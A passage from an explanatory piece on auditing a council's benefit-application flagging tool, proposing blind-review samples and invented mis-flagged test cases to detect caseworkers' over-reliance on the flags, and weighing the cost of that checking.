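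The same check can reveal growing reliance on the flags if the council adds extra flagged applications to the sample. Suppose caseworkers who can't see the flags find half of the flagged applicants eligible, while those who can see them find only 30% of similar applicants eligible. Either the flags are helping caseworkers find real problems, or caseworkers have started to follow them too readily, and the investigators' answers would show which. Spatola also recommends testing whether users still notice a tool's failures after long exposure. The council could do this by adding invented applications with wrong flags to the queue, so that no real applicant would suffer if a caseworker missed an error.

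Investigating 50 cases a month at two hours each would take 100 hours, and the extra flagged cases would add to that. The council should subtract the cost of this work from the tool's savings before buying it, because a later manager who needs to save money could easily stop the sampling. The harm would not be visible at first, since Ruth would still get a decision and the agreement rate on the manager's screen might go up.
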